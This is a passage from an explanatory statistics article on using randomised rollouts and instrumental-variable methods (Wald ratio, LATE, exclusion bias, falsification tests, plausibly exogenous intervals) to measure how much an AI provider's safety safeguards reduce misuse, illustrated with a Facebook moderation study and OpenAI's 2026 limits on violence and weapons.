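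Defiers can also distort the ratio. Suppose that 65% of accounts are compliers, whose misuse the safeguard lowers by 10, and 5% are defiers, whose misuse it lowers by 40. Coverage could still be 70% and 10%, so π stays at 0.60. But the rollout takes coverage away from the defiers and raises their misuse, so ρ is 0.65 × (−10) + 0.05 × 40 = −4.5. The ratio is then −7.5, a smaller reduction than the true one in either group. If the safeguard lowered the defiers' misuse by 130, the ratio would be zero, even though the safeguard helped with every account it changed. Girard and Guyonvarch explain that Angrist and Imbens introduced monotonicity to exclude such cases. The alternative was to assume that the treatment affects everyone equally, which is usually harder to believe. A few defiers distort the ratio only slightly if the safeguard affects them about as much as it affects compliers. If it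 lowered misuse by 10 in both groups, the ratio in this example would again be −10.

### The standard error

A misuse rate p measured on n accounts has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. With a million accounts in each half, the standard error of ρ is the square root of (0.0034 × 0.9966 + 0.0040 × 0.9960)/1,000,000, which is 0.86 per 10,000. Dividing by the first stage gives a standard error for β of 0.86/0.60 = 1.43 per 10,000. The 95% interval for β is −10 ± 1.96 × 1.43, or −12.8 to −7.2 per 10,000.

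This shortcut treats π as though it were known exactly. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) calls it the Bloom method and identifies it as the first term of the delta method, a standard way to approximate the variance of a quantity calculated from several estimates. *A Two-stage Inference Procedure for Sample Local Average Treatment Effects* (2024) gives the full formula, which in the present notation is:

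se(β)² = [se(ρ)² − 2β × cov(ρ, π) + β² × se(π)²] / π²

The formula includes the covariance term because the same accounts supply both the numerator and the denominator. In the running example, the two extra terms raise the standard error only from 1.4310 to 1.4313. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a version without the covariance, for studies that estimate the numerator and denominator from separate samples. In that version, the last term is negligible when β × se(π) is small compared with se(ρ). Here those figures are about 0.005 and 0.86. Misuse is rare and coverage is common, so a large provider will usually estimate the first stage far more precisely than it needs to.

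The shortcut is exact when the safeguard has no effect, because both extra terms contain β. Otherwise, its error depends on the size of the effect and on the confounding between treatment and outcome, as *When Screening Misleads* (2026) shows for genetic instruments. In the running example, the shortcut's result is very slightly too small because covered accounts misuse the system more while the safeguard reduces misuse.

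Dividing by π also adds no evidence that the safeguard works, because it scales the estimate and its standard error by the same factor. The estimate is about seven standard errors from zero both before the division (−6/0.86) and after it (−10/1.43).

Dividing by a smaller first stage magnifies the noise in the estimate. Imbens reanalyses an experiment on 2,861 patients in which randomly chosen doctors received letters encouraging them to give flu vaccinations. The letters raised vaccination by 11.9 percentage points and lowered flu-related hospitalisation by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1. The Wald ratio is a reduction of 12.5 points with a standard error of 9.0, so the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 30 points to an increase of about 5. Imbens adds that the true uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers randomised doctors and the available data do not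 show which patients shared a doctor. A provider that assigned its rollout by company rather than by account would have to allow for the same kind of grouping. A weak first stage also makes the normal approximation behind these intervals unreliable, but a first stage of 0.60 is far from weak.

### The compliers' own misuse rate

A reduction of 10 per 10,000 would be large if the compliers' misuse rate without the safeguard were 12 per 10,000, and small if it were 500. An analyst can use subtraction to calculate the compliers' average misuse rate from the logs, but cannot identify individual compliers, because a covered account in the reached half may be either a complier or an always-taker.

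In the half that the rollout has not reached, the uncovered accounts are compliers and never-takers, and 2,700 of them misuse the system, or 27 for every 10,000 accounts in that half. In the reached half, only never-takers are uncovered, and 780 of them misuse it, or 7.8 for every 10,000 accounts in that half. Both halves have the same mix of types, so the difference of 19.2 per 10,000 must come from the compliers. Compliers make up 60% of each half, so their misuse rate without the safeguard is 19.2/0.60 = 32 per 10,000.

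The covered accounts give the compliers' misuse rate with the safeguard. In the reached half, 2,620 always-takers and compliers misuse the system, while in the other half 1,300 always-takers do. The difference is 1,320 accounts, or 13.2 per 10,000, and dividing it by the compliers' share of 0.60 gives a rate of 22 per 10,000. The safeguard lowers the compliers' misuse rate from 32 to 22 per 10,000, or by 31%. The delta method gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 39% for this reduction.

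Other percentages are easy to calculate from the same logs, but they don't measure the same thing. Dividing 6 by 40 gives 15%, which is how much the rollout lowered misuse across the half of accounts it reached, including those whose coverage it did not change. Dividing 10 by 40 gives 25%, which has no clear meaning because it compares the effect on compliers with the misuse rate of all accounts.

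The subtraction also provides a rough check on the assumptions. No group can have a negative misuse rate, so a clearly negative result would mean that at least one assumption is false. In the flu experiment, the subtraction gives a hospitalization rate of about −0.5% for vaccinated compliers, though Imbens reports that the discrepancy is not statistically significant. The running example passes the check easily, but many rollouts with a direct effect would pass too.

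### Two-stage least squares

Researchers often report instrumental-variable results from two-stage least squares. The first regression predicts each account's coverage from the instrument, and the second regresses misuse on predicted coverage. With one binary instrument and no other variables, the coefficient on predicted coverage is the Wald ratio.

In the running example, the first regression predicts coverage of 0.70 for every account in the reached half and 0.10 for every account in the other half. Because predicted coverage takes only these two values, the second regression fits a line through a misuse rate of 40 at coverage of 0.10 and a misuse rate of 34 at coverage of 0.70. The slope is (34 − 40)/(0.70 − 0.10) = −10.

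Running the two regressions by hand gives the right slope, but the second regression gives at best the shortcut standard error because it treats predicted coverage as data. Statistical packages restore the missing terms by calculating the residuals from actual coverage.

The regression form is useful for adjusting for account traits. Suppose a provider splits accounts at random within each region but reaches a larger share of accounts in some regions than in others. The analyst then has to compare accounts within regions. *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (2025) warns that controlling for such traits can change what the estimate means. The estimate remains an average of effects with no negative weights only if the analyst controls for the traits flexibly, for instance with a separate term for each region. A single linear term for a region's average income would not generally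 be enough.

### Automated moderation of Facebook comments

The closest precedent on a real platform is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), a study of 412 million public Facebook comments that 1.3 million adult US users made between June and August 2022. One of the three researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner.

A classifier scored each Facebook comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. The researchers wanted to know whether hiding and deleting comments changed what people wrote afterwards. Exempting some users from moderation at random would have left harmful comments on the site, so they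 used the thresholds instead.

The researchers used a fuzzy regression discontinuity. Comments that score just above a threshold should closely resemble those just below it, but they are much more likely to be deleted. The threshold does not decide every case, because user reports can get a comment below it deleted and other systems can protect a comment above it. Crossing the threshold therefore works like Z in a rollout, and deletion works like D. The researchers divided the jump in later rule-breaking at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per user, the estimated effect of deletion would be −0.12 violations per user. They calculated the ratio by two-stage least squares, giving more weight to comments closer to the threshold.

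The researchers measured rule-breaking by counting the later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, labeled "interventions" in the table. "First offenders" had no recent violations, and repeat offenders had one. Facebook also suspended repeat offenders from posting for a day, and the researchers left that day out of the follow-up period. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Action and group | Follow-up | Effect on later interventions | Effect on number of comments |
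|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, first offenders | 7 days | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) |
| Deletion, first offenders | 28 days | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) |
| Deletion, repeat offenders | 7 days | −0.107 (−0.187 to −0.027) | −3.37 (−8.35 to 1.61) |
| Deletion, repeat offenders | 28 days | −0.277 (−0.483 to −0.072) | −9.84 (−42.03 to 22.34) |
| Deletion, threads of up to 20 comments | Rest of thread | −0.946 (−1.59 to −0.299) | −13.16 (−21.23 to −5.10) |
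| Deletion, longer threads | Rest of thread | 2.27 (−3.02 to 7.56) | 43.22 (−82.98 to 169.41) |
| Hiding, first offenders | 7 days | 0.007 (−0.011 to 0.026) | −0.568 (−1.41 to 0.272) |

First offenders just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 interventions over the next seven days, so a reduction of 0.117 is about half. This fraction is approximate because 0.23 is the average for everyone just below the threshold, not just compliers. Hiding had no significant effect on later rule-breaking in any group. In short threads, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants by 0.876 interventions per thread (0.218 to 1.53).

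Part of the fall in rule-breaking came from people commenting less. First offenders just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments and posts in the week, and deletion lowered that by 4.55. Interventions per comment therefore fell by roughly a quarter, compared with half for total interventions. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the effect on commenting faded while the effect on rule-breaking lasted. The lasting effect on rule-breaking is well supported, but it is less certain that the effect on commenting faded, because the 28-day interval for comments is wide enough to include a reduction of 10.

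The design passed several checks. The researchers repeated the analysis on each user's behaviour before the comment in question, which deletion could not have affected, and found no significant jumps. They also found no sign that users adjusted their comments to score just below a threshold. But the measure of rule-breaking came from Facebook's own systems. If people learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed, interventions would fall even if the number of threats did not.

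#### Whether exclusion holds in the Facebook study

A comment just below the deletion threshold has already passed the hiding threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving a comment fully visible. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that their figures may therefore understate the full effect of deletion. The near-zero estimates for hiding make a large understatement less likely, though they apply at a lower score, where comments are milder.

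Deletion also comes with a warning, so someone who behaves better afterwards may be reacting to the loss of the comment, the warning or both. The warning violates exclusion if the analyst wants the effect of deletion alone, but not if the treatment is defined as deletion with a warning. For repeat offenders, the treatment also includes the one-day suspension.

Redefining the treatment in this way does not solve the problem for a provider that emails every account its rollout reaches. Never-takers get the email too, so it depends on Z rather than D. The Facebook study would have a comparable violation if crossing the threshold had consequences even when the comment stayed up, such as closer scrutiny of the author's later comments.

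An AI provider whose classifier blocks requests above a fixed score could use the same design without withholding the safeguard from anyone. The provider would learn how a block changes the later behaviour of people whose requests score close to the threshold. But everyone in such a study already has the safeguard, so the design would leave out people who never attempt misuse because the safeguard is there. It would also provide little information about blatant requests, which score far above the threshold. A comparison of covered and uncovered accounts can include both the deterred people and the blatant requests.

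### Accounts that the LATE leaves out

The LATE applies only to compliers, who are 60% of accounts in the running example. Athey and Imbens (2016) explain in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* that the data cannot show the effect on the other accounts, because nobody observes always-takers without the treatment or never-takers with it. Any estimate for these groups has to be an extrapolation.

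Economists and statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who wrote, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". The computer scientist Judea Pearl asked whether researchers study compliers out of interest or because the mathematics allows it. Imbens replies that the LATE is a second-best answer. He argues that if a medical trial had enrolled only men, researchers should report the result for men and acknowledge the limitation rather than discard the trial. He concedes that compliers are a slightly worse case, because nobody can identify every complier.

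The objection matters less for some rollout decisions than for others. If a provider plans to extend the same rollout to the unreached half, coverage will change only for that half's compliers, so the LATE describes the accounts affected. The LATE is much less useful for deciding whether to force an update on accounts with old software, which are never-takers, or to remove the classifier from accounts that the provider's safety staff selected, which are always-takers.

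The gap matters most if misuse is concentrated outside the compliers. In the running example's unreached half, the 40 misusing accounts per 10,000 are made up of 19.2 compliers, 13 always-takers and 7.8 never-takers. Compliers are less than half of the misusing accounts, despite being 60% of all accounts. About a third of the misusing accounts are always-takers, who are only 10% of all accounts and misuse at this rate even with the safeguard on.

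The estimate of how much misuse the safeguard prevents among always-takers depends almost entirely on how the analyst extrapolates. There are 200,000 always-takers across the two halves, with a misuse rate of 130 per 10,000. If the safeguard lowers their rate by 10 per 10,000, as it does for compliers, it stops about 200 of these accounts from misusing the system in the study week. If it cuts their rate by 31%, also as it does for compliers, their rate without it would be 189 per 10,000, and it stops about 1,180. It stops 600 among the reached compliers. The logs are equally consistent with both assumptions, and also with the safeguard stopping none of the always-takers because determined misusers get round it.

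*Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* notes that a single figure for everyone requires extra assumptions about how effects vary, the standard one being that the effect is constant. Without such assumptions, the analyst can still calculate bounds on the average effect over all accounts by letting the unobserved misuse rates take every value from 0% to 100%. In the running example, that effect could lie anywhere from a reduction of about 1,000 per 10,000 to an increase of about 3,000 per 10,000. Imbens recommends reporting such bounds alongside the LATE, since the bounds alone would not show that the safeguard clearly reduces misuse among compliers.

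The analyst can also compare the types where the logs allow it. Athey and Imbens discuss tests built on such differences. When covered, always-takers have a misuse rate of 130 and compliers 22, so there is little reason to expect the safeguard to affect them equally. When uncovered, never-takers have a rate of 26 and compliers 32. Extrapolating the compliers' effect to never-takers is therefore more plausible than extrapolating it to always-takers, though groups with similar misuse rates may still react differently to a safeguard. There is also no sign that misusers keep old software to avoid the classifier, since that would probably make the never-takers' rate higher than the compliers'.

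Account traits can help show which accounts the LATE describes. *Abadie's Kappa and Weighting Estimators of the Local Average Treatment Effect* (2022) reviews a result by the economist Alberto Abadie that the data identify the distribution of recorded traits among compliers as well as their average outcomes. Suppose new accounts make up 20% of all accounts, and the rollout raises coverage by 30 percentage points among them and by 67.5 points among older accounts. New accounts then contribute 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 of the first stage of 0.60, so they are 10% of compliers. If new accounts are responsible for much of the misuse, the LATE gives them too little weight for it to represent the whole service.

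The intention-to-treat effect, another name for the reduced form, avoids the question of who the compliers are, but Athey and Imbens warn that it may not carry over to a setting where a different share of people take the treatment. The effect of −6 per 10,000 depends on 60% of accounts changing coverage. If the provider later makes the safeguard work on old software, the next rollout will turn some never-takers into compliers, and the reduced form will probably change. The Wald ratio may change too, because it will average over a different group of accounts, so two well-run rollouts of the same safeguard can produce different ratios that are both correct.

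## How a rollout can change misuse without the safeguard

The Wald ratio treats the whole difference in misuse between the two halves as an effect of coverage. If the rollout also changes misuse in some other way, the estimated effect of the safeguard includes that change and magnifies it, because the calculation divides it by the first stage. Imbens describes the exclusion restriction, which rules out such changes, as the most critical and usually the most disputed assumption behind instrumental variables. In the flu experiment, for example, a doctor who got the letter might also have protected patients in ways other than vaccination.

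Random assignment does not prevent this problem. During the Vietnam War, the United States used a lottery to decide which men it could draft, and economists have used the lottery as an instrument for military service. *Labour by Design* (2022) points out that some draft-eligible men might have left the country to avoid serving, which could have changed their later earnings even though they never served. In *Conscription and Military Service*, Wang and Flores-Lagunes (2018) calculated bounds on the lottery's effects without assuming that it worked only through military service. Their bounds suggest that the lottery increased incarceration and reoffending through other channels.

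### The size of the bias

Suppose the rollout has the same direct effect γ on every account it reaches. Misuse then changes by γ among always-takers and never-takers, and by β + γ among compliers. Averaging over the three types in the running example gives:

ρ = 0.10γ + 0.30γ + 0.60(β + γ) = πβ + γ

ρ/π = β + γ/π

The bias is therefore γ/π. If warning emails lower misuse by 3 per 10,000 in every reached account, the bias is −3/0.60 = −5 per 10,000. The table lists the alternative hidden rates mentioned earlier. They fit the same logs, but under them the safeguard lowers compliers' misuse by only 5 per 10,000.

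| Type | Share | Rate if not reached | Rate if reached | Change through coverage | Direct effect | Contribution to ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10% | 130 | 127 | 0 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Compliers | 60% | 30.5 | 22.5 | −5 | −3 | −4.8 |
| Never-takers | 30% | 29 | 26 | 0 | −3 | −0.9 |
| All accounts | 100% | 40 | 34 | | | −6.0 |

The Wald ratio is still −10, twice the true effect. A larger rollout would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. If the rollout directly raises misuse instead, the ratio understates the safeguard's benefit. For example, if γ were +3, a ratio of −10 would mean that the safeguard lowers compliers' misuse by 15.

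The direct effect may also differ between types. Writing p for a type's share and using the initials of the types as subscripts, the bias becomes:

bias = γ<sub>C</sub> + (p<sub>A</sub>γ<sub>A</sub> + p<sub>N</sub>γ<sub>N</sub>)/p<sub>C</sub>

In 1996 Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin worked out the bias when the instrument directly affects only noncompliers. The term for compliers disappears, leaving the average direct effect on noncompliers multiplied by the odds of being a noncomplier. In the running example, the bias is −3 × 0.4/0.6 = −2, so the safeguard's true effect would be −8. Angrist and colleagues thought that anything affecting noncompliers would plausibly affect compliers too, but a provider could create a similar situation by writing only to customers whose old software can't support the safeguard. Only never-takers would get the message, and the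 bias would be −3 × 0.3/0.6 = −1.5.

*Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions* (2019) derives a similar formula for trials in which only people assigned to the treatment can get it. The bias from noncompliers is smaller than the direct effect on them if more than half of the assigned group takes the treatment, and larger if less than half does. In a simulation in *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification*, 15% of units were compliers. The treatment's effect on them was 0.50, and the direct effect on everyone else was 0.20. By the formula above, the bias would be 0.20 × 0.85/0.15, or about 1.13, which is more than twice the treatment's effect on compliers.

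The simulation also showed that the bias shrinks when the analyst can identify groups with a higher share of compliers and give them more weight. In the account example, the rollout raised coverage by 30 percentage points among new accounts and by 67.5 points among older ones. A direct effect of −3 would add −10 to the Wald ratio for new accounts, but only −4.4 to the ratio for older ones. A larger ratio among new accounts could therefore reflect a direct effect, although the safeguard might also work better on them.

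### Direct routes from the rollout to misuse

A reaction is a direct effect of the rollout, and belongs to γ, if it would also occur in an account that the rollout reaches but the classifier doesn't cover, for instance because the account runs on old software. Reactions that occur only because coverage has changed belong to β, even if the classifier never blocks anything. They include giving up after a refusal, rephrasing the request, and deciding not to try because the classifier is active.

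The most obvious direct route is a notice sent to every reached account. It probably reduces misuse, because some people will stop if they think the provider is watching. In the logs, both attempted and completed misuse would fall among reached accounts without coverage, starting when the notice arrives rather than when the safeguard becomes active. Sending the notice a week before activation would make it easier to tell which of the two the fall followed. Some notices depend on behaviour. OpenAI says that an automated system tracks each account's policy violations and sends warnings to its user. If a rollout made that system stricter for every reached account, the extra warnings would be a direct effect of the rollout, whereas extra warnings that follow only from the new classifier's blocks would be part of β.

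A model or policy update that ships with the safeguard can raise or lower misuse on its own. A new model may refuse more harmful requests, but a more capable one may attract misusers or give them more useful answers. The logs should record which model served each conversation, so the analyst can check whether the two halves used the same versions. Legitimate use may change too, for example through longer conversations or a different mix of tasks. Providers have good reasons to release such changes together. When OpenAI introduced short-lived summaries of safety-relevant context, it also trained ChatGPT to use that context more carefully. An analyst who compared users with both changes to users with neither could not tell how much each contributed.

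A more sensitive detector raises recorded misuse without changing what people do. In the earlier example, it raised the recorded rate by 5.1 per 10,000. Running the old detector on stored conversations from both halves would show how much difference the new one makes.

Extra enforcement, such as closer human review or faster bans, usually reduces misuse, but the reduction may come late. An account that the provider bans on Wednesday for misuse on Tuesday still counts as misuse for that week, so the ban lowers the rate only from the following week. Closer review may raise the first week's rate by confirming cases that reviewers would otherwise have missed. To detect extra enforcement, the analyst can look for a higher rate of bans and suspensions among accounts that the rollout reached but the safeguard did not cover.

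False refusals can drive away ordinary users. If the safeguard's own classifier causes them, their effects are part of β. But a stricter model that reaches every account in the first half would have a direct effect, because its false refusals would reduce conversations per assigned account even where the safeguard is inactive. Confirmed misuse per assigned account should barely change, since ordinary users were not misusing the system.

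Finally, some users will probe the new limits to see what the system still answers. Probing increases attempts and may also increase completed misuse. Probing prompted by a refusal is part of β, but probing prompted by a notice also happens in uncovered accounts, where there is no new classifier to block it. Signs of probing include a burst of similar requests soon after the notice, many of them from accounts with no history of misuse. Reviewers need a rule for whether probing counts as misuse.

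The γ in the bias formula is the sum of all these effects. Suppose a notice lowers misuse by 4 and curiosity about the new limits raises it by 1, so that γ is −3. If the curiosity fades after a week but the notice keeps its effect, γ becomes −4 and the bias grows from −5 to −6.7, even though the safeguard works as before. Opposite effects can cancel, and then the ratio is correct even though the rollout affects misuse directly.

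### OpenAI's October 2026 limits on violence and weapons

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT says about violence and weapons in a post called "Community safety report and new protections for teens". *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the post, the safeguards would begin rolling out "in the next few weeks". Users could therefore learn about the limits before the limits applied to them.

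The announcement also covered several changes at once, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, describes. Imagine that OpenAI introduced the whole package in random order, and that an analyst wanted to know the effect of the weapons limits for teenagers alone. The changes would then play different roles in the analysis:

| Change | Who it applies to | Role in the analysis |
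|---|---|---|
| No practical information about weapons and security systems | Teenagers | The safeguard under study |
| Less detail about past mass attacks | All users | Direct effect, through a policy change |
| ChatGPT can end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several | Users whose chats show such signs | Direct effect, through enforcement |
| Stronger prediction of users' ages | Users whom the system now places in the teen version | Raises coverage, but also brings the teen version's other features |
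| Planned alerts to parents when OpenAI pauses an account for repeated talk of violence | Teenagers whose parents have linked accounts | Direct effect, through deterrence |

Age prediction is the hardest of these to classify. It moves more users into the teen version, which increases the first stage, as a rollout should. But those users also get the rest of the teen version, so the analyst must either study that version as a whole or accept that part of the estimated effect comes from features other than the weapons limits. Misclassified adults can leave the teen version by verifying their age, so coverage again depends partly on users' choices.

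The weapons limits will probably affect many harmless conversations. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reports that the limits apply even if a question "appears harmless". Some teenagers with ordinary questions may therefore use ChatGPT less. This reaction would belong to β because the weapons limits themselves would cause it.

Everyone can read a public announcement, unlike an email to reached accounts, so its effect cancels in a comparison between two random halves in the same week if both halves react alike. The halves might react differently if some people hurried to ask their questions before the limits reached them. In the running example, if this raised misuse in the unreached half from 40 to 41, the Wald ratio would change from −10 to −11.7. The announcement could also deter people in the unreached half who wrongly believed that the limits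 already applied to them, which would make the ratio too small in magnitude.

A comparison over time would need a baseline from before 30 October, but other changes fall close to that date. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an update to the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and a new version of the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, on 29 October. Users whom the new limits had not reached also had earlier protections. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described in April how the company trains ChatGPT to respond when conversations move towards threats or harm. Any estimate would therefore measure what the new limits add to those protections.

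OpenAI's published figures are unlikely to settle the question. Rijo notes that the company reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no figure for any earlier quarter. Referrals also depend on how hard OpenAI looks for threats, so the number could rise while violence-related misuse falls. The company's first Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, which includes several months before the new limits and at most two months after the rollout began. Unless the report gives figures by month or by group of accounts, readers will not be able to separate the two periods.

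### When the rollout order is not random

A direct effect of the rollout changes what reached accounts do, but a similar bias arises if those accounts would have behaved differently even without the rollout, which violates independence. Suppose a provider reaches its riskier regions first, and the reached half would have had a misuse rate of 43 without the rollout, compared with 40 in the other half. If the rollout lowers the reached half's rate by 6, to 37, then ρ is −3 and the Wald ratio is −5 instead of −10, so the safeguard appears half as effective as it is.

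*Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) proves that the bias of an instrumental-variable estimate has one part due to direct effects and another due to non-random assignment. Both parts are multiplied by the same factor, which depends on the strength of the instrument. In the running example, a difference of 3 between the halves changes the Wald ratio by 5, whether the difference comes from an email or from the order of the regions.

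Data from before the rollout can often distinguish a direct effect of the rollout from the provider having reached riskier accounts first. If those accounts were riskier, their misuse rate should already have been higher in earlier weeks. A direct effect should appear only when the rollout or its notice arrives. This check is less reliable if risk changes quickly, for example if the provider brings forward accounts whose misuse has just spiked.

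A rollout that starts from a random list can also lose its randomness. Account managers might let important customers postpone the change, or safety staff might move suspicious accounts to an earlier date. The analyst should then define Z by the half the provider originally assigned each account to. The accounts that moved will make the first stage smaller, but the comparison will still be between randomly assigned halves.

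### Misuse that moves to other accounts

If one account's coverage affects misuse on another account, this interference can also look like a direct effect. *Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions* explains that people can react to their own assignment without violating the usual assumption of no interference, but spillovers between people may violate it.

In the running example, suppose that some people whom the safeguard stops in the reached half switch to accounts in the unreached half, raising the misuse rate there from 40 to 42. Then ρ becomes 34 − 42 = −8, and the Wald ratio becomes −8/0.60 = −13.3. The safeguard looks more effective because some of the misuse has moved to the unreached half.

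The ratio overstates the benefit by a factor of two. The reached half has 600 fewer misusing accounts than it would have had without the rollout, but the other half has 200 more, so the service has 400 fewer overall. This is a net reduction of 6.7 per 10,000 among the 600,000 reached compliers. When the safeguard reaches the remaining accounts, the people who moved may give up, find a way around it or go to a competitor, and the original comparison cannot show which.

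Displacement can be harder to see if people open new accounts, because an analyst who follows only the accounts that existed at the time of the random split will miss the new ones. The ratio would still be −10, but the provider would overestimate how much misuse it had prevented across the service. The provider could check for new accounts that share a payment card or device with a recently blocked one.

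Interference can also make the safeguard look less effective. If reached users tell others that the provider has become stricter, misuse in the other half might fall from 40 to 38, and the ratio would be −4/0.60 = −6.7. The safeguard would then have prevented more misuse than the comparison shows, because it would also have deterred people in the other half.

A provider can measure such effects by varying the scale of the rollout. Imbens describes an experiment in which Crépon and colleagues offered job training on different scales in different labour markets and found that the scale substantially affected the average effects. A provider could similarly reach 20% of accounts in some randomly chosen regions and 80% in others. If misuse moves between accounts within a region, unreached accounts should have a higher misuse rate in the 80% regions. An effect only on reached accounts would not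 produce this pattern. The comparison would miss people who move to an account in another region.

### What the logs can rule out

No test can prove the exclusion restriction, because the two sets of hidden rates in the running example produce identical logs. But some logs are incompatible with the assumptions. When each account either misuses the system or doesn't, the safeguard can change the misuse rate among compliers by at most 100 percentage points, so ρ cannot be larger in size than π if all the assumptions hold.

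This condition is almost useless when misuse is rare. In the running example, the difference in misuse, ρ, is 0.0006 in size, and π is 0.60. To violate the condition, ρ would have to be more than a thousand times larger, which would make it many times the misuse rate.

Separating accounts by coverage gives stricter conditions. Without defiers, compliers are the only accounts whose coverage differs between the halves, so they can only add to the covered accounts in the reached half and to the uncovered accounts in the other. This leads to two inequalities, here in misusing accounts per 10,000 accounts in each half:

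- Covered accounts with misuse must be at least as common in the reached half. They number 26.2 there and 13 in the other half.
- Uncovered accounts with misuse must be at least as common in the unreached half. They number 27 there and 7.8 in the reached half.

Two similar inequalities apply to accounts without misuse, but a rollout that changes coverage as much as this one easily satisfies them. The compliers' misuse rates came from the differences of 13.2 and 19.2, so the two inequalities for accounts with misuse are equivalent to the earlier check that neither rate is negative. The flu data narrowly failed that check.

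Many substantial direct effects would violate neither inequality. With the original hidden rates, a direct effect would violate the first only if it cut misuse among covered accounts in the reached half from 37.4 to below 18.6 per 10,000, and the second only if it raised the never-takers' rate from 26 to above 90 per 10,000. The tests are especially poor at detecting when a notice deters never-takers, which is one of the most likely direct effects, because such deterrence makes uncovered misuse in the reached half even rarer and so can't violate the second inequality.

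Tests of the assumptions have more power in groups where the rollout barely changes coverage, because few compliers could account for a difference in misuse. If the rollout cannot change a group's coverage at all, any difference in misuse beyond chance counts against the assumptions. These zero-first-stage groups can also help measure the rollout's direct effect on misuse.

It can also help to count each account's misuse events instead of recording only whether it had any. Suppose that covered accounts with ten or more misuse events in the week make up 2 of every 10,000 accounts in the unreached half, but only 1 in the reached half. The share of covered accounts with any misuse could still satisfy the first inequality, but the share with ten or more events would violate it. Faster suspensions in the reached half could produce this pattern by stopping heavy misusers before their tenth event.

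Balke and Pearl proposed the first test of this kind in 1997, and several later refinements apply only when the instrument and the treatment each have two values. Miranda (2026), in *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects*, extends the approach to treatments with several levels and to assumptions less restrictive than monotonicity. When the instrument has two values, Miranda's conditions are sharp, meaning that any data that satisfy them are compatible with the assumptions, so no other test of the same variables could find a violation.

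The method limits how large each type can be. For each outcome, the analyst counts the covered accounts per 10,000 in each half and keeps the smaller count. The sum is the largest number of always-takers the data allow. In the running example, this gives 13 accounts with misuse and 987 without, or 1,000 per 10,000. That matches the 10% coverage in the unreached half, so the data don't require any defiers. If the reached half had only 10 covered accounts with misuse per 10,000, the limit would be 997. At least 3 accounts per 10,000 would then have to be defiers, unless exclusion or independence were false.

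Miranda also shows how to distinguish failures of exclusion from failures of monotonicity. Monotonicity concerns only how the rollout affects coverage, so the coverage records may be enough to reject it. This check is weak when the safeguard is simply on or off, because monotonicity then requires only that coverage be at least as high in the reached half. The check is more useful when there are several levels of coverage. For example, a provider might offer partial blocking to approved security professionals and full blocking to everyone else. If full blocking is less common in the reached half than in the other half, by more than chance can explain, the rollout must have moved some accounts to a lower level, which monotonicity rules out. If the coverage records pass this check but the misuse data violate the wider set of conditions, a direct effect or a non-random rollout order becomes the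 more likely explanation.

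## Confidence intervals that allow for a direct effect

An analyst cannot rule out a direct effect of the rollout from the logs, so they have to state how large that effect might be and carry the uncertainty into the estimate. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012) describe four ways to do this in *Plausibly Exogenous*. They call an instrument plausibly exogenous if its direct effect is probably small but not necessarily zero. Two of their methods start from a range of possible direct effects. Three of the four, all except the simplest, can use a probability distribution over those effects.

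### One equation for two unknowns

All four methods use the same model of misuse:

Y = βD + γZ + ε

Here ε stands for everything else that affects an account's misuse, and random assignment makes it unrelated to Z. The model gives the same relation as before, ρ = πβ + γ, or in the running example:

−6 = 0.60β + γ

This is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of values fit the logs equally well:

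| Direct effect (γ) | Safeguard's effect (β) |
|---|---|
| +1 | −11.7 |
| 0 | −10 |
| −1 | −8.3 |
| −3 | −5 |
| −6 | 0 |

The ordinary Wald ratio gives a single estimate by setting γ to zero. *Practical considerations for questionable IVs* (Clarke and Matta, 2018) describes this as a strong prior belief, because it amounts to certainty that the rollout has no direct effect on misuse.

For any other value of γ, the analyst subtracts that value from the outcome of every account in the reached half and estimates the ratio as usual. If γ is −3, the adjusted misuse rate in the reached half is 37, and the estimate is (37 − 40)/0.60 = −5. The standard error stays at about 1.43, because subtracting a constant from every outcome in that half adds no noise.

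The calculation still works if the rollout's direct effect varies between accounts, although the model appears to assume that it is the same for all of them. γ is then the average direct effect across all reached accounts, and β is the safeguard's effect on compliers. For example, a message that lowers misuse by 3 but goes only to never-takers, who are 30% of accounts, has an average direct effect of −0.9. The range chosen for γ should therefore reflect the average over the whole reached half, not the effect on the people who react most.

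### The union interval

The simplest method requires only a smallest and a largest plausible value for γ.

1. Choose the range, for example −3 to +1.
2. For each value in the range, adjust the outcome and calculate the ordinary 95% confidence interval for β.
3. Report the interval from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit.

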